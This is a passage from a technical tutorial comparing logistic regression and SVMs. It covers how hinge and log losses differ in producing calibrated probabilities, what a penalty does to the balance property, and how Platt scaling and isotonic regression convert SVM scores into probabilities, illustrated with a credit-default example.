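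Estimating D from a sample is difficult because few cases lie near the kink. Zhou, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Smoothed Support Vector Machines in High Dimensions*, smooth the kink with a narrow bell curve so that they can calculate the loss's curvature. They then correct the weights for shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty and obtain 95% intervals. They warn that intervals based on the unsmoothed loss may perform poorly in finite samples.

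Intervals for SVM weights take more work to compute than those for logistic regression, and they estimate the weights that would minimise hinge loss in the population rather than log odds ratios. Without a standard interval, it is harder to tell whether the ranking of the weights is noise, though the ranking itself doesn't change. L1-penalised logistic regression needs a similar correction, so the SVM's disadvantage is clearest against an unpenalised model with a few features chosen in advance.

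### Which examples set the weights

In both methods, with an L2 penalty, the weight vector is a sum of training examples:

w = Σ a_i y_i x_i

Zhu and Hastie derive this form for logistic regression by setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero. The multiplier a_i is then C times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. In the SVM it depends on the slope of the hinge loss instead:

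| Margin yz | Multiplier, logistic regression | Multiplier, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88C | C |
| 0 | 0.50C | C |
| 1 | 0.27C | between 0 and C |
| 3 | 0.05C | 0 |

This difference can change the ranking. In the colon data, normal samples usually contain more muscle than tumours do, so a muscle gene separates typical samples without being related to cancer. When Guyon and colleagues used all 62 samples, the first muscle gene ranked 41st with the SVM. It ranked fifth when they scored genes separately, and of two other linear classifiers that fit the average case, one ranked it fourth and the other first. They attribute the SVM's result to its support vectors, which included tumours with a lot of muscle and normal samples with little. These would be misclassified using a muscle gene alone. They did not test logistic regression, in which typical samples keep some influence. With only 31 training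 samples, the SVM also ranked a muscle gene first.

Guyon and colleagues admit that a ranking based on borderline cases needs clean data. Their seven-gene SVM had seven support vectors, and four of them are among the six colon samples whose labels Ambroise and McLachlan list as doubtful. Logistic regression also gives a mislabelled example a large multiplier, but there the other 61 samples all affect the weights too.

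### Where the two methods meet

On separable data, the two rankings can become the same. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression fitted without a penalty by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They proved that the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the maximum-margin SVM, even though the training does not explicitly maximize the margin.

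The proof starts from the fact that, without a penalty, the weights grow without limit on separable data. Once an example has a large margin, its pull on the weights is close to e^(−margin). By this formula, an example with a margin of 1 pulls e, or about 2.7, times as hard as one with a margin of 2. When the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20, and the first example pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. In the end only the examples with the smallest margin matter, and the weight vector points in the direction of a sum of those examples with non-negative multipliers. These conditions define the maximum-margin solution.

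After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

where ŵ is the SVM's weight vector and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The approach is very slow, since the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the late stage of training as increasing the norm of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

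The formula means that odds ratios never settle as training continues. The exponential of ŵ_j ln t is t raised to the power ŵ_j, so if a feature's SVM weight is 0.5, a hundred times as many steps multiply its odds ratio by about ten. The ranking of the weights stabilizes, but their scale keeps growing, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Logistic regression then loses its main advantage over the SVM. This is common in genetics, where Zhu and Hastie note that a few dozen samples with thousands of genes are usually separable.

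Soudry and colleagues' result is for a model without a constant, and adding one in the usual way leads to a slightly different boundary from the standard SVM's. In their experiment, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, did not reach the maximum-margin direction. With a fixed penalty, the weights stay finite and generally point in a different direction from the SVM's, though they approach it as the penalty shrinks to zero.

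### What a kernel does to the weights

Many people think of an SVM as a black box because they have a kernel SVM in mind. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two cases, and the score becomes

z = Σ a_i y_i K(x, x_i) + b

With the plain product x·x′ as the kernel, this is the linear SVM again. Multiplying out the quadratic kernel (x·x′ + 1)² for two features shows that the SVM is then linear in x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, apart from constant factors. If x₁ is missed payments and x₂ is the debt ratio, three of these five terms contain missed payments. The effect of one more missed payment depends on how many the borrower already has and on the debt ratio, so no single number can describe it. With the 7,129 genes of the leukaemia data, the SVM would have about 25 million terms.

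The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), expands into infinitely many terms. The score adds up how close a borrower is to each support vector, counting defaulters positively and repayers negatively. One more missed payment brings a borrower closer to some support vectors and further from others, so it may raise one person's score and lower another's.

Features can still be ranked when an SVM uses a nonlinear kernel. Guyon and colleagues extend their method to kernels by keeping the multipliers fixed, deleting one feature from the kernel and measuring how much the SVM's objective changes. They tested it on a checkerboard pattern, where the class depends on two features jointly and neither is useful alone, and added 50 features of pure noise. With a quadratic kernel and 40 training examples, the method picked the right two features in 28 of 30 trials. But the resulting number has no sign, so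 it doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature would help a borrower.

Logistic regression also loses its weights when it uses a kernel. Zhu and Hastie write its score as a sum of products between the new case and the training cases, as with the SVM, and replace those products with a kernel to get kernel logistic regression. The score is still a log-odds, but missed payments no longer have a single odds ratio. The formula is also longer than the SVM's because it keeps every training case.

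| Model | One weight per feature | Score modelled as log-odds | Cases in the formula for w or z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logistic regression | yes | yes | all |
| Linear SVM | yes | no | support vectors |
| Kernel logistic regression | no | yes | all |
| Kernel SVM | no | no | support vectors |

The kernel therefore reduces readability more than the choice of loss does, and its effect is the same with logistic or hinge loss. With hinge loss, the weights no longer give odds ratios or easy standard errors, and the order of the features can change because borderline cases have more influence. Anyone who compares ordinary logistic regression with scikit-learn's standard SVM classifier, which uses a Gaussian kernel by default, changes both the loss and the kernel, and is likely to attribute the effects of both to the SVM.

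## Why does log loss yield probabilities when hinge loss does not?

Swersky's derivation of the SVM from logistic regression doesn't settle whether the SVM's score can still be read as log-odds. Suppose thousands of the lender's borrowers have identical records, and a fraction q of them defaulted. The classifier must give them all the same score z. Raising z fits the defaulters better but the repayers worse, and the best compromise depends on the loss.

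### The best score for one group

With log loss, the average loss over the group is

q ln(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − q) ln(1 + e^z)

The slope of this expression in z is p − q, where p is the sigmoid of z. The loss falls as long as p is below q and rises once p is above it, so the lowest point is at p = q, or

z = ln(q/(1 − q))

The best score is the log-odds of the group's true default rate, and the sigmoid turns it back into q.

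With hinge loss, the average for scores between −1 and 1 is

q(1 − z) + (1 − q)(1 + z) = 1 − (2q − 1)z

This is a straight line. If q is above one half, it slopes down all the way to z = 1. Beyond that point the defaulters cost nothing more, but the repayers cost more and more, so the loss rises again. The best score is therefore +1 for every q between one half and 1. By the same argument it is −1 for every q between 0 and one half. The table gives the average loss for a group with a default rate of 60% and another with 90%:

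| Score z | Log loss, q = 0.6 | Log loss, q = 0.9 | Hinge loss, q = 0.6 | Hinge loss, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.41 | **0.67** | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | **0.80** | **0.20** |
| 2.20 | 0.98 | **0.33** | 1.28 | 0.32 |

Log loss gives the two groups different scores, 0.41 and 2.20, while hinge loss gives both +1. Zhang, Dai and Jordan state both results, which date from the early 2000s, in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (2012).

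Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, try to work backwards from the hinge score to q. A score of exactly +1 is compatible with any probability between one half and 1. A score strictly between −1 and 1 is optimal only if q is exactly one half, and a score above 1 only if default is certain. Taken literally, SVM scores of −0.7 and 0.7 would therefore both mean a 50% chance of default.

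A lender who refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default should accept a group with a 10% default rate and refuse one with a 30% rate, but hinge loss is lowest when both groups get a score of −1.

### Proper losses and links

A loss for probability forecasts is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast p equals the true probability q, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Log loss is strictly proper. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome coded as 0 or 1, is not proper. If q is 0.6, its expected value is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster judged by absolute error therefore minimizes the expected loss by rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

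Linear models produce scores rather than probabilities, so they also need a link, a function that converts a probability into a score. Its inverse converts the score back. For logistic regression the link is the logit and its inverse is the sigmoid. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, ask when a loss that depends only on the margin has a link that makes it proper. Write φ for the loss and φ′ for its slope. At the best score for a group, the defaulters' pull upwards balances the repayers' pull downwards:

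q φ′(z) = (1 − q) φ′(−z)

Solving for q gives the only inverse link that can work:

q = φ′(−z) / (φ′(−z) + φ′(z))

For log loss this formula is the sigmoid. For the exponential loss e^(−yz), which some boosting methods use, it is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), so the score is half the log-odds. Applying the ordinary sigmoid to such a score would turn a true probability of 90% into 75%.

Reid and Williamson's formula requires a loss with a slope everywhere, and hinge loss has none at a margin of 1. At other margins its slope is either −1 or 0, so the formula gives one half for scores between −1 and 1, and 0 or 1 outside that range. For every other probability, the best score is at one of the two kinks, −1 for probabilities below one half and 1 for those above.

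Smoothing the kink separates them. Reid and Williamson consider the loss

ln(1 + e^(α(1 − yz))) / α

which approaches hinge loss as α grows. For any finite α it yields probabilities. With α = 10, the best scores for q = 0.6 and q = 0.9 are 0.93 and 1.21. With α = 100, they are 0.993 and 1.021, so an error of less than 0.03 in the score is enough to confuse 60% with 90%. Zhang and colleagues study the same family and propose using it to estimate class probabilities for SVMs.

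With log loss, a forecast whose expected loss is close to the minimum is also close to the true probability. Mey and Loog show that if the expected loss for a given input exceeds its minimum by ε, the forecast is off by at most √(ε/2). An excess of 0.02 therefore means an error of at most 0.10.

### One threshold or all of them

For any threshold c between 0 and 1, one can define a loss that penalises a forecast only when it falls on the opposite side of c from the outcome, with penalties set so that c is the right place to switch decisions. Reid and Williamson show that every proper loss is a weighted sum of such losses, after subtracting any penalty for a perfect forecast. In log loss, the weight on threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is positive everywhere. A forecast that minimises expected log loss must therefore be on the same side of every threshold as the true probability q, so it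 must equal q. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, use the same decomposition to build one set of forecasts for many users who penalise errors differently.

Minimising hinge loss shows only whether q is above or below one half. To move that threshold to 0.2, the lender can multiply the hinge loss by 0.8 for defaulters and by 0.2 for repayers. For scores between −1 and 1, the slope of the average loss is then 0.2 − q, so the best score is +1 for groups with a default rate above 20% and −1 for those below. Each new threshold requires training another SVM. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that trains a series of SVMs with different weights and estimates q from the weights at which the prediction changes.

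### More data does not help

A 2006 survey of SVMs listed estimating class probabilities as an open problem. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe replied in *Comment* (2006) that the answer was already known and was negative. Under reasonable conditions on the kernel and the penalty, the SVM's score converges to the label of the more likely class, +1 or −1, so in the limit it contains no further information about the class probabilities. They conclude that minimising hinge loss cannot amount to fitting a probability model, because different probabilities can lead to the same score.

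More data can make an SVM's scores less informative, although it makes most estimates more so. As the SVM comes closer to its target, it gives more similar scores to borrowers with different risks.

### An exception: squared hinge loss

Not every SVM has this problem. Some linear SVMs, including the default version of scikit-learn's LinearSVC, square the hinge loss. The average loss for scores between −1 and 1 is then

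q(1 − z)² + (1 − q)(1 + z)²

and its lowest point is at z = 2q − 1. Default rates of 60% and 90% get scores of 0.2 and 0.8. To recover the probability, one computes (z + 1)/2 and, as Mey and Loog specify, replaces results below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1.

In a linear model, this link also gives the weights a simple meaning. If the link fits the data, a weight of 0.2 means that one more unit of the feature raises the probability by 10 percentage points, until the prediction reaches 0 or 1. This is easier to explain than an odds ratio, but it requires the true probability to rise in a straight line between those limits.

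Because squared hinge loss is one-sided, it can recover probabilities that ordinary squared loss misses. Mey and Loog give an example with three cases at x = −1, 0 and 3, whose true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1. The score z = 2x − 1/3 recovers all three after the cut-off, and squared hinge loss does not penalise the third case for its score of 5.67. Ordinary squared loss, (1 − yz)², does penalise it, so its best line gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.28 and 1 instead.

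Margin-based classifiers therefore differ among themselves, and the name "SVM" doesn't settle whether a score can yield a probability.

### The price of a shorter formula

With hinge loss, the formula for the score needs only the support vectors, which can be a small part of the training data. Squared hinge loss lacks this advantage. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, proved that this advantage conflicts with estimating probabilities.

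For example, in a group with a default rate of 90%, the SVM gives everyone a score of +1. The 10% who repaid then have a margin of −1, and each pulls the score down with full force. An equal number of defaulters, about 10% of the group, is enough to balance that pull, so the remaining defaulters have no influence on the score. About 20% of the group are therefore support vectors, twice the 10% error rate of the best possible classifier. With log loss, every case influences the score, as it does with squared hinge loss in any group where both outcomes occur.

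Bartlett and Tewari also examine a mixture of the two hinge losses. The table shows the results in the limit of unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model:

| Loss | Best score, q = 0.6 | Best score, q = 0.9 | Values of q one can recover | Support vectors, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.41 | 2.20 | all | 100% |
| Squared hinge | 0.20 | 0.80 | all | 100% |
| ⅓ squared hinge + ⅔ hinge | 0.40 | 1 | ¼ to ¾ | 40% |
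| Hinge | 1 | 1 | none | 20% |

Every case in the range where q can be recovered becomes a support vector. Bartlett and Tewari show that sparseness returns only when the range is narrowed from the outside, not when some probabilities in the middle are given up. A lender with a threshold of 0.2 can't use the mixture in the table, because 0.2 falls just outside its range. An equal mixture would widen the range to between 1/6 and 5/6, but by Bartlett and Tewari's formula, 60% of the cases at q = 0.9 would then be support vectors.

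The conflict matters little for a linear model, because the lender needs only the weights and the constant to score a new applicant. Sparseness matters much more when the model uses a kernel.

### What happens with a linear score

The convergence to +1 and −1 assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every kind of borrower its own score. A linear SVM can do this in very simple cases, such as when its only feature is whether the borrower missed a payment last year, because the constant and the weight can together produce any pair of scores. Suppose 30% of borrowers who missed a payment default, and 10% of those who didn't. Hinge loss is lowest when both scores are −1, so the feature's weight is zero. Logistic regression gives it a weight of 1.35, or an odds ratio of 3.9. The feature nearly quadruples the odds of default but has no effect on the SVM's scores, because default is the less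 likely outcome in both groups. Someone who read the SVM's weight as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that missed payments are irrelevant.

With numeric features, a linear score moves gradually between −1 and +1 rather than jumping, because each further missed payment adds the same amount. The score usually still rises with the probability of default. In large samples, it always does so under the condition that Chang, Park and Yan gave for recovering the ratios between the true weights. The score can therefore rank borrowers well by risk even though the loss does not fix a scale, and Platt scaling relies on this ranking when it converts scores into probabilities.

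Mey and Loog prove that minimising a suitable proper loss recovers the true probabilities if and only if the model can represent them. For linear logistic regression, the true log-odds must therefore be a weighted sum of the features. Otherwise, for instance when the model leaves out a curve or an interaction, minimising log loss gives only the best approximation the model can represent, even with unlimited data.

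### Totals that match

Logistic regression has another property that holds even when the model is wrong. Let d_i be 1 if borrower i defaulted and 0 if not, and let p_i be the predicted probability. The slope of a borrower's log loss in the score is p_i − d_i, the prediction minus the outcome. Without a penalty, the total loss is lowest where its slope in the constant and in each weight is zero:

Σ p_i = Σ d_i

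Σ x_ij p_i = Σ x_ij d_i for each feature j

The first equation is the balance property. If 100 of the lender's 1,000 training borrowers defaulted, the predictions add up to exactly 100.

The second equation gives a similar guarantee for each feature. Suppose one feature is 1 for the 200 borrowers who rent their homes and 0 for everyone else, and 30 of the renters defaulted. Both sums then include only renters, so the renters' predictions add up to 30 and average 0.15, their observed default rate. The predictions for the other 800 borrowers must add up to the remaining 70 defaults, so their average also matches their default rate. For a numeric feature, the equation matches a weighted total. If the 100 defaulters had 120 missed payments between them, multiplying each borrower's missed payments by the predicted probability and adding up the results also gives 120.

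Insurers value this property because it guarantees that the total price in the fitted model equals the total loss in the data (Wüthrich, 2026, *The Balance Property*). *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) adds that if the totals also match within each group, each group's prices cover its own losses on average, so no group systematically subsidises another.

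The balance property requires a loss and link that together make the slope exactly the prediction minus the outcome, which properness alone does not guarantee. Probit regression also minimises log loss, but it replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve, so its predicted totals generally don't match the observed totals.

For a standard SVM with an unpenalised constant, setting the slope of the loss with respect to that constant to zero shows only that the two classes exert equal total pull on it, which gives no information about the default rate. Squared hinge loss comes closer, because with the inverse link (z + 1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, predicted and observed defaults have equal totals as long as no example has a margin below −1.

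### Multiaccuracy

Computer scientists who study fairness have a name for the version with features. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, call a predictor multiaccurate for a set of functions c(x) if

|average of c(x)(d − p)| ≤ α

for every function in the set. Here α is the allowed error, and the functions often mark groups of people. Unpenalised logistic regression meets this condition with α = 0 on its training data, for each of its own features. The guarantee doesn't extend to renters with high debts, for example, unless the model has a feature for that combination.

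Multiaccuracy only compares averages over a whole group, so unlike calibration it doesn't require that 30% of the borrowers with a prediction of 0.3 default. Multicalibration combines the two by requiring predictions to be right on average within each group at each predicted value. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that many of multicalibration's fairness and accuracy guarantees don't follow from multiaccuracy, but that multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve, for instance by minimising log loss over linear combinations of the functions.

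Calibration also takes more data. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that no method can guarantee both multiaccuracy and calibration with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases. For multiaccuracy alone, the error can shrink at about n^(−1/2). A hundred times as much data can therefore divide the error by about 10 for multiaccuracy alone, but by at most about 6 for both.

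### What a penalty does to the totals

A penalty changes the equations because the slope of the loss no longer has to be zero at the minimum. It only has to cancel the slope of the penalty. With the L2 penalty in the form that Fan and colleagues use, the condition for each weight becomes

Σ x_ij (d_i − p_i) = w_j / C

If renters get a positive weight, their predictions now add up to too little. Suppose renting is the only feature and the constant is not penalised:

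| Penalty | Weight for renting | Average prediction, renters | Average prediction, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| C = 1 | 0.58 | 0.147 | 0.088 |
| C = 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.106 | 0.098 |

A weak penalty has little effect with this many borrowers, but a strong one pulls both groups' predicted probabilities towards the overall rate of 0.10. The predicted total still matches the observed total because the constant has no penalty. Some software penalises the constant as well, and then the totals are no longer guaranteed to match.

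Gopalan and colleagues use the same slopes to prove that, with an L1 penalty, the average error for each feature is at most α, the strength of the penalty added to the average loss. The error is exactly α unless the feature's weight is zero, in which case it may be smaller. With α = 0.005, the renters' average prediction is 0.125 instead of 0.15. At α = 0.01, the weight reaches zero and everyone's prediction is 0.10.

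The bound is an average over the whole dataset, so it allows larger errors in small groups. Renters are a fifth of the data, and an α of 0.005 shifts their average by 0.025. In a group that makes up 2% of the data, the same α allows an error of 0.25. A lender who penalises a model to make it shorter and easier to explain may therefore misjudge risk most in small groups.

The L1 result also applies when correcting an existing predictor. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) keeps the predictor's log-odds as a fixed part of the score and fits L1-penalised weights on top of it. The fixed part drops out when we differentiate the score with respect to the weights, so the same bound holds for the corrected predictions.

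If only the overall total is wrong, changing the constant is enough. *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data* (2022) does this for mixed models, which add effects for individual companies or branches and mostly lack the balance property. In models of the logarithm of the expected damage, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted damage to the constant. Wüthrich finds that imposing the balance property as a constraint during fitting works better than two popular corrections. A logistic model has no such simple formula for correcting the constant, but raising the constant raises every prediction, so the lender can search for the value at which the totals match.

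## Can an SVM be given calibrated probabilities afterwards?

A lender who already has a linear SVM can turn its scores into probabilities without retraining it. One simple idea is to rescale the scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

(z − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The results look like probabilities, but they are usually not calibrated. Suppose the true log-odds of default are 2z and the scores run from −3 to 3:

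| Score z | Rescaled score | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

These points form an S on a reliability diagram, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. A linear SVM's curve has this shape in scikit-learn's *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers*, which tests four methods on 100,000 synthetic cases. The scikit-learn manual attributes the S to the SVM's focus on cases near the boundary. But the rescaling alone can produce an S, since logistic regression's score would also give one if someone rescaled it linearly instead of applying the sigmoid.

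Rescaled scores also depend on the lowest and highest raw scores. If one new borrower had a raw score of 9, everyone with a raw score of zero would drop from 0.50 to 0.25, although their risk had not changed.

### Platt scaling

John Platt replaced the straight line with a sigmoid in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999). The method has four steps:

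1. Train the SVM on part of the data.
2. Compute its score f for labelled cases that it has not seen.
3. Find the A and B that minimise the log loss of p = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)) on those cases.
4. Apply the same formula to the score of each new case.

Here f is the linear score z. A is normally negative, so a higher score means a higher probability.

The second step needs unseen cases because the SVM has fitted its training data too well. Many support vectors have a margin of exactly 1, for example, which is unlikely for new cases. A sigmoid fitted to training scores would be too steep and give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. Platt suggests holding back 30% of the data, or splitting it into three parts and scoring each part with an SVM trained on the other two.

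Platt chose a sigmoid because the scores within each class looked more exponential than normal, and Bayes' rule applied to two exponential curves gives a sigmoid. Using one assumes that the log-odds are linear in the score. An earlier approach fitted a normal curve to each class's scores and combined the two with Bayes' rule. If those curves have different widths, the log-odds are quadratic in the score, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower risk.

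### Softened targets

If every held-out defaulter has a higher score than every repayer, A has no finite best value, just like the weights of unpenalised logistic regression on separable data. Platt avoids this by replacing the outcomes 1 and 0 with

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negatives

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives among the held-out cases. With 30 defaulters and 270 repayers, the targets are 0.969 and 0.004. With only 3 defaulters, their target would be 0.8, so the fit is more cautious when there is little evidence.

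At the best B, the predicted probabilities add up to the same total as the targets, which is 30.06 in the example with 30 defaulters. Platt scaling therefore gives the SVM almost the same balance property as logistic regression, though on the held-out cases rather than the training data.

### Repairs to the algorithm

Platt published pseudocode for fitting A and B. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found a bug in it. The pseudocode used the last example's target for every example when computing the log loss. Its rule for choosing step sizes also did not guarantee reaching the minimum.

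The arithmetic could fail too. With f = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the probability p is so close to 1 that a computer working in double precision evaluates 1 − p as exactly zero. The true value is about 10⁻²⁸. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and Platt's code substituted −200. Lin and colleagues rewrote the loss for a target t as

t(Af + B) + ln(1 + exp(−Af − B))

when Af + B is at least zero, with a matching formula for negative values. Neither formula subtracts p from 1 or takes the exponential of a large positive number.

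They also proved that the loss is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum, and replaced Platt's search with a form of Newton's method that always converges. After fixing the bug in Platt's code, they compared the two algorithms on 110 SVMs for each of two datasets. On the first dataset, both reached the same loss. On the second, Platt's algorithm averaged 589 overflow errors per fit and a final loss of 158.62, while the new one averaged no errors and a loss of 157.83. Platt's average loss was only about 0.5% higher, but his algorithm sometimes failed to find a decent solution. LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, has included the new algorithm since version 2.6.

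### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling can only fit a sigmoid, while isotonic regression can fit any step function that never falls as the score rises. It uses the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose six held-out borrowers, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth outcomes fall from 1 to 0, so the method replaces both with their average. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

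This example also shows why isotonic regression needs more data. It gives the two lowest-scoring borrowers a 0% chance of default based on only those two cases. If a later borrower with an equally low score defaults, the log loss is infinite. According to scikit-learn's documentation, which cites a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, isotonic regression performs as well as or better than Platt scaling when there are more than about 1,000 cases.

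The steps make the classifier harder to explain. One more missed payment may leave a borrower on the same step, with the same probability, or move the borrower up to a much higher step, so no single odds ratio can describe its effect.

### How well do the corrections work?

In 1999 Platt used three datasets to compare an SVM plus sigmoid with a kernel classifier trained directly on penalised log loss. Neither was better overall, and their probabilities were of similar quality. Adding the sigmoid also often reduced the SVM's classification errors, because the probability can cross one half at a score other than zero. Platt reports a case where it crossed at −0.17.

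*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) tested a wider range of methods and found Platt scaling particularly effective for SVMs and boosted trees. The scaling had less effect on logistic regression, whose probabilities were already well calibrated. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) again tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression, this time on ten methods. It used only 5,000 training cases per problem, even though one problem had more than 500,000 labelled cases, so its results may not carry over to large datasets.

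Recent comparisons differ on which correction is best. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that isotonic regression gave an expected calibration error 22% lower on average than Platt scaling did, and prefers it for most purposes. Its SVM used a Gaussian kernel.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers, including logistic regression and an SVM, on 30 datasets. Isotonic regression slightly increased the log loss on average but reduced the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, by 3.7%. This may be because log loss penalizes a confident mistake without limit. In the example of the six borrowers, a forecast of 0% for someone who defaults adds at most 1 to the sum of squared errors. Expected calibration error also limits the effect of such a mistake, because it averages it with the other cases in its bin.

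Platt scaling cut the log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, which Manokhin and Grønhaug compare to a coin toss. Two other methods were more reliable:

- Beta calibration, which adds a third parameter so that the curve need not be symmetrical, improved the log loss in 67.1% of cases.
- Venn–Abers prediction improved it in 63.2%. It runs isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were negative and once as if it were positive, and combines the two answers p₀ and p₁ as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Answers of 0.30 and 0.36 become 0.34.

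These percentages are a poor guide to what Platt scaling does for SVMs, because they cover all 21 classifiers and several of the strongest had little to gain from calibration. Log loss also requires probabilities, so even the "uncalibrated" SVM's scores must already have been converted to probabilities in some way. Calibration also used up part of the training data, so a worse result could come from the smaller training set rather than from the calibrator.

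The choice of input may also explain the mixed results. *CalArena* (2026), another benchmark, distinguishes between applying Platt's sigmoid to a model's log-odds and applying it to its probabilities. Setting A = −1 and B = 0 leaves a good model unchanged if the input is log-odds, but no values of A and B do so if the input is probabilities. For example, a sigmoid that maps the probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 to themselves turns 0.99 into 0.94. Manokhin and Grønhaug define calibration as a map from probabilities to probabilities, so their version may have made good models worse. A raw SVM score doesn't have this problem, because it isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

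With enough held-out data, a more flexible curve can beat the sigmoid. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compares corrections on 104 binary datasets. Adding a squared term to the log-odds made little difference when there were few calibration cases, but helped when there were more. But with a squared term, the effect of one more missed payment depends on the borrower's score, as it does with isotonic regression.

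### Probabilities without a second fit

In *Probabilistic methods for Support Vector Machines*, Sollich (1999) derives probabilities from the SVM itself. The sum that an SVM minimises resembles the negative logarithm of a probability. The penalty ½‖w‖² corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on the weights, and C times the hinge loss would be the negative logarithm of the probability of a label, apart from a constant. But the probabilities of the two labels don't add up to 1 at every score. With C = 2, they do at scores of −1 and 1, but at a score of zero they add up to only 0.27.

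Sollich treats the missing 0.73 as a "don't know" outcome. In this model, each such outcome restarts the process that generates the data, so finished datasets contain relatively few cases near the boundary. Among the cases that do appear, the log-odds are 2Cz when the score z is between −1 and 1, and they rise half as fast outside that range.

This formula requires C, which the SVM's scores don't determine. The scores depend only on C multiplied by the scale of the kernel, so the same scores are compatible with different values of C. A score of 0.5 would mean a probability of 0.88 with C = 2 but 0.73 with C = 1. Sollich proposes choosing the C that makes the observed data most probable, and recovers about 1.8 from 50 artificial cases generated with C = 2. Those cases came from the model, so the test doesn't show that the model fits real data. Lenders with many borderline applicants would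 have reason to doubt that the model fits their data. Platt scaling makes no assumption about how many cases lie near the boundary, and its probabilities can be checked on the held-out cases.

### A scaled linear SVM is a logistic model

Applying Platt scaling to a linear SVM has a consequence that people seldom mention. The log-odds of Platt's p are −(Af + B). Putting in the linear score f = w·x + b gives

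log-odds = (−A)w·x − Ab − B

This is the formula for a logistic regression with weights −A·w_j and constant −Ab − B. The SVM's original weights had no useful unit, but multiplying them by −A turns them into changes in log-odds, whose exponentials are odds ratios.

Suppose the lender's SVM is

z = −1.6 + 0.5 × (missed payments) + 0.2 × (debt ratio) − 0.04 × (years with employer)

and Platt scaling gives A = −1.8 and B = 0.3. The log-odds of default are then 1.8z − 0.3, or

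−3.18 + 0.90 × (missed payments) + 0.36 × (debt ratio) − 0.072 × (years with employer)

Our applicant, with 2 missed payments, a debt ratio of 3 and 5 years with the employer, has an SVM score of −0.2. The log-odds are −0.66 and the probability is 0.34, close to the 0.33 from the lender's logistic regression. The odds ratios are also similar:

| Feature | SVM weight | Scaled weight | Odds ratio, scaled SVM | Odds ratio, logistic regression |
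|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 2.23 |
| Debt ratio | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| Years with employer | −0.04 | −0.072 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The lender can now also change the decision threshold without training another SVM. If it sets the threshold at a probability of 0.2, which corresponds to a score of about −0.60, it refuses everyone above that score, including our applicant.

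The lender can do anything with this model that it could do with the formula of a logistic regression, such as split a score into contributions or draw up a scorecard. The odds ratios are only as good as the sigmoid's fit, which the lender can check on a reliability diagram.

### What scaling cannot change

Platt scaling multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it cannot change their relative sizes. If we multiply the scaled weights by the standard deviations used earlier for the lender's borrowers, we get 0.63 for missed payments, 0.54 for the debt ratio and −0.50 for employment. The logistic regression had 0.56, 0.60 and −0.70, which reverses the order by size. The two models give our applicant almost the same probability, even though missed payments have the largest weight in the SVM and employment has the largest in the logistic regression.

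Scaling also cannot restore information that is missing from the SVM's scores. In the earlier example with a single yes-or-no feature, hinge loss gave both groups of borrowers the same score, so any function of that score also gives them the same probability.

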